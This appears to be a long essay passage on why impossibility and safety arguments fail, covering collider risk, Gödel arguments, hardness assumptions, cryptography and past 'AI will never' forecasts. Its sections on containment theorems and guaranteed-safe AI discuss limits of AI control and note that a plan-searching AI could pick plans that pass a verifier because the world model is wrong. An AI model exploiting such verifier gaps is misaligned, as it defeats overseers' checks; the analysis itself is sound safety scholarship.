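To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. The estimate is rough at best. They concede that the hard sciences may have fewer errors, and a flaw serious enough for a retraction need not affect the number a reader cares about.

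"Probing the Improbable" suggests examining an argument's theory, model and calculations separately, since any one of them can be wrong when the others are right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model of the bomb left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

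### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might produce a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists calculated, in about 30 steps, that the chance was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

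The safety case was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, that anyone who considers the question must live on a planet that survived, however dangerous the collisions are. Their corrected estimate of the risk was under one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held up despite the flaw. Ord and colleagues use this example to show that experts miss flaws. It also shows why a flawed safety argument is not itself much evidence of danger.

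Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume this without an argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

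A physicist could fairly reply that 0.15 percent is far too high for a disaster with no known mechanism that survives scrutiny. But that reply is another argument that could itself be wrong. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of a safety analysis of the Geneva collider, has spoken of probabilities below 10^-40. The physicist's reply could support a very low probability, but hardly one that low. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but that was to be expected whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion, so it is almost no evidence for one estimate over the other.

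Separate arguments for the same conclusion make it more certain. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that black holes made by the collider would not be dangerous. First, the black holes would evaporate. Second, if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar black holes made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. Third, if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. There is a danger only if all three arguments fail. If two arguments each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If they share a theory, the chance is higher because one error in the theory could undermine both, just as one fault in a logging system can make many reports unreliable.

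Ord and colleagues admit that their paper could be mistaken. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the original estimate of one in a billion, and a 10 percent chance that they are right and the estimate should be one in a million. The average is then 0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the original estimate.

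### Perceptrons

This reasoning also applies to mathematical theorems. Other people, or a computer, can check every line of a proof, but a theorem applies only to things that fit its definitions, and somebody has to argue that a real machine does.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a simple kind of learning machine that classifies pictures made of black and white points. It has a set of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points, and each detector outputs 1 or 0. The machine multiplies each output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the sum is above a threshold. Training changes only the weights and the threshold.

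Minsky and Papert proved that if no detector is connected to every point, no choice of weights, and so no amount of training, lets the machine tell whether the number of black points is odd. For example, suppose there are two points, and each detector outputs 1 if its one point is black and 0 otherwise. The weights are *a* and *b*, and the machine answers "yes" when the weighted sum is above a threshold *t*. With no black points the sum is 0 and the answer should be "no", so *t* can't be below 0. With one black point the answer should be "yes", so *a* and *b* must both be above *t*. Then *a* + *b* is above 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both points are black.

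An extra unit between the detectors and the output fixes this. The unit outputs 1 only when both points are black, and its weight is −2. With *a* = *b* = 1, the sum is 0 for no black points, 1 for one and 0 for two, so a threshold of one half gives the right answer in each case. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could do this, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", meaning the extension to many layers, and called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement.

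Many readers nevertheless concluded from the book that neural networks in general were a dead end. They had combined a theorem about networks with one layer of adjustable weights with a hunch about networks with more. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed to the decline of neural-network research in the 1970s, since funders had other reasons to be disappointed. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a method for training networks with several layers, and such networks learnt the odd-or-even task on small inputs. The theorem is still true, but today's language models have many layers, so they don't meet its premises.

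### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Both started from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. For any set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove G, so G is true.

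Suppose a mathematician is a machine whose provable statements are exactly those of F. According to Lucas and Penrose, the mathematician can see that G is true. F can't prove G, so the mathematician is not that machine. The same argument applies to any other F.

The extra premise is that the mathematician can know that F is consistent. Gödel's proof shows that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to establish that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas had published. A system that captured everything a mathematician could prove would be extremely complicated, and mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege believed that the axioms he had proposed as a foundation for arithmetic were consistent until Bertrand Russell showed him in a 1902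 letter that they led to a contradiction.

Lucas replied that anyone who claims that a mind is a particular machine should be willing to vouch for that machine's consistency, and that once they do, the mathematician can assert G. This works against an opponent who claims to know which machine the mathematician is, but not against one who says only that the mathematician is some machine. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that we might be machines without being able to find out which. Penrose later offered a version that starts from the assumption that we know our own mathematical reasoning is sound. David Chalmers answered that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction doesn't show that we aren't machines.

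Putnam's objection seems decisive. Even if it failed, the argument would show only that no machine matches everything a mathematician can know. A machine could fall short of that and still find proofs no mathematician had found. The argument also concerns only systems that never contradict themselves, which excludes a language model that sometimes makes mistakes.

### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use a related result to argue for a limit on human control of AI rather than on AI itself. They consider superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

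The proof relies on Turing's theorem that no program can always tell whether another will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether running a given program would harm humans. For any program T, we could build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program would harm humans exactly when T stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T stops. Since T could be any program, this contradicts Turing's theorem, so no such checker can exist. To apply the result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and receive any input.

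The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. An operator only needs to be right about the program they are deciding whether to run, and many programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints a greeting and stops. The operator can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" but is otherwise right, and block any program that gets that answer. This would stop every harmful program, but also some harmless ones. It fails to count as containment only because the definition requires the strategy to let every harmless program run. The title *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is therefore a much stronger claim than the theorem.

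Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that engineers prove things about particular programs, a practice called formal verification, but they say that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language, and its input would be the state of the world. The point about the language is weak, because in 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, and seL4 is several thousand lines of C, a general-purpose language. The point about the world is much stronger, since nobody knows how to write down "harms humans" in a form that a proof could use, but Turing's theorem doesn't show that nobody ever will.

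An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used in 2016 now supports the reply to their argument, which is that a particular system can be verified even where no general method exists. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general method can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that the answer for programs with five states was still unknown, with about 40 unresolved cases that experts believed would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state case and checked the proof by computer. The collaborators also found a six-state program whose behaviour depends on a problem, resembling the Collatz conjecture, that nobody then knew how to solve, so even a small increase in program size can make verification much harder.

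Alfonseca and colleagues end with the more modest claim that there are mathematical limits to using one AI to guarantee "a null catastrophic risk" from another. They note that people use smartphones every day without such a guarantee, but doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence. That doubt may be reasonable, but it needs evidence about how such systems behave, and so does the informal argument that alignment must fail.

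### "Computationally infeasible"

People also call a task impossible when every method would take too long. Computer scientists can rarely prove this, because they would have to rule out methods that nobody has thought of. Instead, they usually prove that one task is hard if a second task is hard. They then assume the second task is hard, because decades of research have not found a fast method for it.

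Two of these assumptions failed in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method has an exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the corresponding hypothesis was that no method has an exponent below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave methods that take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for APSP.

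These margins are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, going from *n*² to *n*^1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps. Halving them would take a list of about 10^376 numbers, while the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. These figures also leave out the constant factors in the new methods, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. The result therefore gives no reason to withdraw a claim that a certain computer can't solve 3SUM for a trillion numbers by tomorrow. But the hypotheses were that *no* improvement in the exponent was possible, so even a small one refutes them.

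Many other claims of hardness depended on the two hypotheses. For example, researchers had proved that if 3SUM needs about *n*² steps, so does deciding whether three of *n* points in the plane lie on one line. That proof is still correct, but its premise is false, so it no longer gives any reason to think the problem about points is hard. The problem may still be hard, and the fastest known method still takes about *n*² steps. The new method does speed up all the problems that are *equivalent* to 3SUM or shortest paths, because a faster method for one of two equivalent problems gives a faster method for the other. Alman and Vassilevska Williams therefore regard the result as a success for the field, whose hypotheses "were made to be tested".

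The evidence for the hypotheses had looked good. *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, including Vassilevska Williams, calls the 3SUM hypothesis central to the field. She also wrote, with Chan and Xu, *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, which extended the two hypotheses to lists and networks with arbitrary real numbers. The new method refutes those versions as well.

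Earlier proofs that 3SUM needs about *n*² steps covered only methods that work by comparing simple combinations of three of the input numbers. The new method instead converts the problem into one about triangles in a network and counts the triangles by multiplying matrices. As with perceptrons, a method outside the scope of the proofs succeeded.

The long record of failure was also weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests, because the people who tried had mostly learned the same techniques. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with different algebraic identities, without success. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the method after an Anthropic employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It produced the algorithm in a session with no further human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the algorithm, and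 Claude checked the main results in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed the same month.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain why another central hypothesis in the field, about the time it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be made true, may be more likely to hold. Researchers had long known fast methods for 3SUM and shortest paths in certain more powerful models of computation, such as one in which the computer only has to check a proof of the answer. Many of those shortcuts are missing for the formula problem. Someone assessing an unproved assumption can look for warning signs like these shortcuts, as well as considering how long the assumption has survived.

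### Cryptography

Most of the cryptography that protects the internet depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. Guessing a 128-bit key takes far too long, but concluding that nobody can read an encrypted file also requires assuming that an attacker has no better method. Nobody has proved that for any cipher in common use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". So the discovery changed only what people knew about the cryptography. The companies have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they are moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years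 earlier than planned. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, American security agencies had said on 2 December that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

An outsider can't tell from this how large the weaknesses are. A method that cut the guesses needed to find a 128-bit key from 2^128 to 2^120 would expose a real mathematical weakness, but at a trillion guesses a second the attack would still take about 4 × 10^16 years. The companies decided to bring the move forward by years, which suggests they are worried about a larger weakness than that, or about what someone might find next.

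The newer standards are "post-quantum", meaning that they are designed to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Anthropic and OpenAI say that these standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But the new standards also depend on unproved assumptions. The cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, describes a separate announcement by Anthropic of an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the mathematical puzzles behind them. NIST (2026), the American agency that issues the standards, assessed Anthropic's results and said that it "remains confident" in the standards, while urging cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. Engineers can protect a message with both an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. As with the arguments about black holes, this helps most if the two have no weakness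 in common.

In the 1940s Claude Shannon proved that a message enciphered with a one-time pad reveals nothing about its content except its length, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. He assumed that the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never used twice. During the Second World War, a Soviet manufacturer printed some pages of key more than once, which later allowed American codebreakers to read parts of thousands of messages. Shannon's theorem was correct, but it did not apply to those messages because their keys had been reused.

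### AI with proved safety guarantees

Some researchers want AI systems to come with proofs of safety. The founding proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The proof may show that harm is impossible in the model, or only that its probability is below some limit.

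Software can check such a proof, which removes most of the doubt about the calculations but not about what the theorem means. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that machine-checked proofs in cryptography are very sensitive to how people formulate the theorem, so human experts often have to check the wording.

Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model describes how insulin changes the patient's blood sugar, the specification requires that blood sugar never fall below a safe level, and the verifier proves that under this model it never will. If the model doesn't include exercise and the patient goes for a long run, blood sugar may still drop to a dangerous level, even though the proof is valid. The formula for flawed arguments applies here if A means "the world model fits", and the proof reduces only the first term.

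Proponents reply that all engineering has this limitation, and that a guarantee based on an explicit model is far better than none. The model can allow for a range of responses to insulin and any plausible amount of exercise, and a proof that covers the whole range holds as long as the real values fall within it, though the pump must then be more cautious. Because the model is written down, outsiders can criticize it and test its predictions. The pump can also monitor itself while it runs, and switch to a simple backup mode if its readings leave the range that the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitoring in their approach.

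To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model doesn't fit the patient, and a 1 in 50 chance of serious harm within a year if it doesn't. Without a proof, there is also a 1 in 100 chance of harm when the model does fit, so the total risk is about 1 in 100. A proof that excludes harm within the model lowers the total to 1 in 5,000. If the monitor catches nine out of ten misfits in time, the total falls to 1 in 50,000. This is a great improvement, but harm is still possible, so a safety case that cited the proof would also have to state how confident its authors are that the model fits.

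The reply is convincing for insulin pumps and other systems with a narrow task. It is less convincing for an AI that acts freely in the world, whose model would have to cover people, markets and other AI systems. Unlike the collider, such an AI can also search through thousands of plans for one that scores well and passes the verifier. It may well settle on a plan that passes *because* the model is wrong about it. The chance of harm given a flaw could then be much higher than in a system that isn't searching for anything.

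Later work tries to avoid relying on a single model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues consider a guardrail that keeps many hypotheses about the world and updates their probabilities as data come in. It blocks an action if any still-plausible hypothesis predicts too high a chance of harm. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and other colleagues propose building an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, partly so it can serve as such a guardrail for other systems.

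Requiring a plan to look safe under every plausible hypothesis addresses the worry about searching for mistakes better than relying on a single model does. But the mathematical guarantees in the 2024 paper hold only if the true hypothesis starts with a probability above zero, so they don't apply if the guardrail's designers left it out.

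## The record of claims that AI will never do something

Few people who have said that AI will never do something could cite a theorem. Most argued that nobody had a method, that some principle stood in the way, or that progress was too slow. Ten of the best-known claims, made between 1960 and 2024, have all failed at least in part. We can't infer from these ten how often such claims fail, because a claim often becomes well known by failing. But we can see which step of each argument was wrong.

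### No known method

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952 and later became one of the field's sharpest critics. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, gave the example of a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it in the sentence "The box was in the pen." English speakers know at once that this pen is a playpen, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

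Bar-Hillel's reason was that the sentence is clear only to someone who knows how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and no dictionary or translation program of the time contained that fact. Warren Weaver, who helped start research on machine translation, had suggested in 1949 that a computer could settle a word's meaning from enough of the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader. When colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts people know is unlimited. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might do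 the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for one.

Bar-Hillel was right about the programs of his day. An American advisory committee found in 1966 that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) review of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. Today's language models do translate his sentence about the box and the pen correctly. Readers can check this by asking one for a German translation, since German has different words for the two kinds of pen. The models have something like the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought fanciful, but nobody had to write it. Developers trained them to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and predicting well requires a good deal of information about boxes and pens.

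In *The Future of Machine Translation* (1962), Bar-Hillel called speculation about using learning machines for translation premature at best and a wild fantasy at worst. "Premature" was fair in 1962, but it didn't justify his claim in the same article that the quality of machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific text. His 1960 paper also contains the more careful claim that good automatic translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future", which held up for decades.

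Bar-Hillel's claim about literature is harder to judge. *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (Bar-Hillel, 1954) lists what a good translator of novels needs, including imagination and some knowledge of the author's life. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he had given up all hope that a machine would ever produce an acceptable translation of a real work of literature. Whether a machine has done so depends on what counts as acceptable, and critics disagree about that even for human translators.

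One of Bar-Hillel's arguments is a good example of how to state a limit. In 1962 a human translator charged about £2 for a page of Russian science. Bar-Hillel supposed that 100 scientists would read the page, taking six minutes each over a human translation and twelve over a machine's, and that their time was worth £1 an hour. The extra reading time would cost £10, so even a free machine translation would lose £8 overall. He added that this would hold only as long as the quality of the output didn't improve, so a machine translation that read as easily as a human one would remove the loss without refuting his argument.

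In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that turning left across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine anyone finding the rules that would reproduce what a driver does. Six years later, Google announced that its experimental cars had covered 140,000 miles with a person ready to take over. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that cars run by Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, were giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. Unusual situations still cause trouble, and the same month California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars had entered a construction closure. But Levy and Murnane's example was an ordinary left turn, and their difficulty imagining a solution reflected the limits of the methods they knew.

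The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a more recent claim in a January 2022 interview. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said he believed that no text explains this, so a language model would never learn it from text, however powerful it became. By the following year, language models trained on text were correctly predicting that the object would move. That result alone is weak evidence, because the interview itself explained the answer and may have been in the training data. A fairer test changes the example, for instance to a cup on a tray that someone carries upstairs, and current models handle such variations too. LeCun was probably right that few people write down anything so obvious, but millions of stories about spilled drinks and moving vans contain a good deal of indirect evidence about what happens to objects when their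 supports move.

In each case, the speaker correctly noticed something that programs lacked, but wrongly assumed that people would have to supply it explicitly, as rules or as sentences stating each fact.

### A supposed principle

Other critics gave reasons meant to rule out any method. In *Computers and Common Sense* (1961), the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes machine intelligence impossible. His argument fails for much the same reason as the one Lucas published that year. According to Muehlhauser, Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, because the elements of two languages don't match one to one, and that computers can't have intuition. He offered little support for the second claim beyond Gödel's theorem. In another chapter he seemed to argue that machines can't learn, though he admitted that some programs already learned to play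 draughts. Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters, so the rest of the book may contain better arguments.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered "No". He allowed that some program might beat everyone at chess, but thought it would have to be generally intelligent and might prefer to talk about poetry. He presented this as speculation and said his opinions might change. Davis quotes from the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

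After the world champion Garry Kasparov beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1996, the computer scientist Davis wrote that Hofstadter's forecast had already failed, because Deep Blue could beat almost anyone although it couldn't explain what checkmate was. But he also thought the match had proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, since Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. It could analyse 200 million possible moves a second, according to the magazine Distillations. Hofstadter may well have been right that people play chess with abilities they also use elsewhere, but that doesn't mean a machine needs those abilities to win.

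In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages it intercepts. It does well until an islander chased by a bear asks for help making a weapon from sticks, which the octopus has never seen. In an appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model.

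OpenAI published results for the next version, GPT-3, the same year. After researchers showed it some worked examples, it added two-digit numbers correctly in every trial. OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, so it seems to have been a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. Their thesis about meaning may still be true, since philosophers disagree about what meaning is and someone could hold that GPT-3 did the sums without understanding them. But they were wrong to infer from that thesis a limit on what such a model could do.

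In a 2024 paper whose title began *LLMs Can't Plan*, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models which produce text one token at a time can't plan or check plans by themselves. Such a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas some planning problems require a long search. In their tests, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans worked. Later that year they tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved about 98 percent of their standard block-stacking problems but did much worse on longer problems and on ones with disguised names.

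A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, as the argument assumes, but one that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning does 10,000 times as much as one that writes a single token. Kambhampati's group treated o1-preview as a different kind of system, so their original claim about simpler models can still stand. But a reader who took the paper's title to cover AI systems in general would have been badly misled. By 2026, OpenAI's models were breaking AISI's hardest cyber range without human help, and it is hard to see how they could do that without planning.

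Some sceptics also held that a system trained to imitate human writing could only rearrange mathematics that people already knew. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, the language in which Claude had checked the new 3SUM method, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

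The claim that models like Claude can't find new mathematics is false. No human had the proof before, and Claude found the 3SUM method in a session with no further human input. Alpöge guided the approach to the proof for much of the way, so a sceptic could say that Claude didn't find it alone, though Alpöge has said that Claude was far ahead by the end. The narrower claim, that models trained only to predict text can't find new mathematics, is still open, because developers train models like Claude further by rewarding correct answers.

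### Slow progress so far

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist and Go player Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans at the board game Go. He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months' practice. Go has far more possible moves than chess, so the search that had worked for Deep Blue was little help. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

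Hut's evidence was accurate, and he forecast a century rather than "never". He extrapolated from programs that relied on search and hand-written knowledge of the game, whereas AlphaGo learned to judge positions by studying human games and playing against itself. A rate of progress is evidence about the future only while people keep using similar methods, and the rate doesn't show how long they will. The argument still has some value, since someone who had used it in 1997 to forecast the next ten years of Go would have been right.

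### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used all three kinds of argument, and he was right about more than most of his opponents admitted. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) described a pattern of early success followed by stagnation. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had announced a chess program in 1958, but in its last official game, in 1960, it lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in a decade without getting a system that translated well.

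Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause, which he illustrated with betting on horses. A bettor usually considers a horse's age, its jockey and its past results, but occasionally the race depends on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program would never finish examining every fact of this kind, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the one that mattered. People keep such possibilities at the edge of their attention and notice them when they become relevant. He found a similar difficulty in language, where the meaning of each word depends on surrounding words whose meanings are just as uncertain. A program that has to settle each meaning before it can settle the others can't settle any of them.

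Two later reviews praise Dreyfus for this. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that he was often right, and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser had expected to agree with those who thought Dreyfus was ignorant of the field, but changed his mind after reading the 1965 report. He guessed that he would have found it persuasive at the time, though he couldn't be sure because he knew how the next 50 years had gone.

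Dreyfus's argument is weaker where he generalises from the programs of the 1960s to all digital computers. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas, and expected good progress on simple formal tasks, such as draughts, and limited progress on chess and Go. His table lists "None" as the kind of program available for translating natural language and recognising varied patterns. He concluded that significant progress on those tasks would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain.

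Dreyfus wrote of chess that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He argued that a program can't examine every line of play, so it uses rules of thumb to discard most of them and will sometimes discard the winning one. That is true, but people overlook winning moves too, and a machine only has to make fewer mistakes than its opponent to become champion. Dreyfus conceded that his objection was only a practical one, since a computer could in principle work through the whole game. In 1967 he lost to a chess program called MacHack. When critics made fun of this, he replied that he had only reported, correctly, that no program in 1965 could play even amateur chess.

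Hubert Dreyfus's opponents weren't always careful with his words. AI researcher Seymour Papert wrote a hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, whose preface mocks an argument from 1967. According to Papert, Dreyfus had doubted that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could move fast enough to play ping-pong. If his paraphrase is fair, the doubt was mistaken. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against human players, though it lost to all the advanced ones.

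Dreyfus later said that he had never claimed AI's goals were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues think readers should ignore this denial, because the 1965 report strongly suggests that progress has a limit. There is good evidence for their reading, since Dreyfus wrote that a boundary to progress in AI exists, "near or far off", and that the computer can't receive the information it would need. Muehlhauser reads him more kindly, and thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed in the style of the time. He notes that others, such as Claude Shannon, used the term just as loosely.

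Both readings fit parts of the text, but neither makes Dreyfus an opponent of machine intelligence in general. He explicitly looked forward to nondigital machines. He also compared AI researchers to alchemists, and remarked that people did eventually make gold from lead, but only after they gave up alchemy and reached the level of chemistry or, deeper still, the nucleus. His claim of impossibility seems to cover digital computers, not all machines. When he expanded the report into a book in 1972, he made this clearer by tying the impossibility to techniques conceivable at the time.

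Dreyfus's diagnosis of AI based on facts and rules held up, but his claim about digital computers did not. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer has written. They did much of what he had asked for in 1965, and researchers were simulating them on ordinary digital computers. By then he was also stating his conclusion more carefully, writing that AI based on facts and rules had failed, but that this didn't show it was impossible, because "no one has been able to come up with such a negative proof".

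### Predictions of rapid success

Optimistic predictions from the same period were no more accurate. In a 1957 talk that Dreyfus quotes, Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. He was 30 years early about chess. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that almost no expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

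Simon also famously predicted that machines would be capable, within 20 years, of doing any work that a man can do. People usually date the prediction to 1965, when he included it in a book, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960 and notes that Simon went on to say people would keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and jobs that involve meeting others face to face. Simon was still far too optimistic, but he did not predict that human work would end by 1980. Muehlhauser also questions a quotation from a 1970 article in *Life*, in which Minsky promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has other errors, including the name "Ronald Turing".

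The most optimistic researchers did not represent the whole field. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI, 27 percent expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32 percent expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent expected it to take more than 50 years.

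A funder in 1965 who wanted to know what AI would achieve by 1985 would have done much better to listen to Dreyfus, but Simon would have been the better guide to whether a digital computer would ever beat the world chess champion, translate a newspaper well or prove an important theorem. "Never" and "within ten years" were both wrong about chess, and someone who believed neither could have revised their view as evidence came in over the next 40 years.

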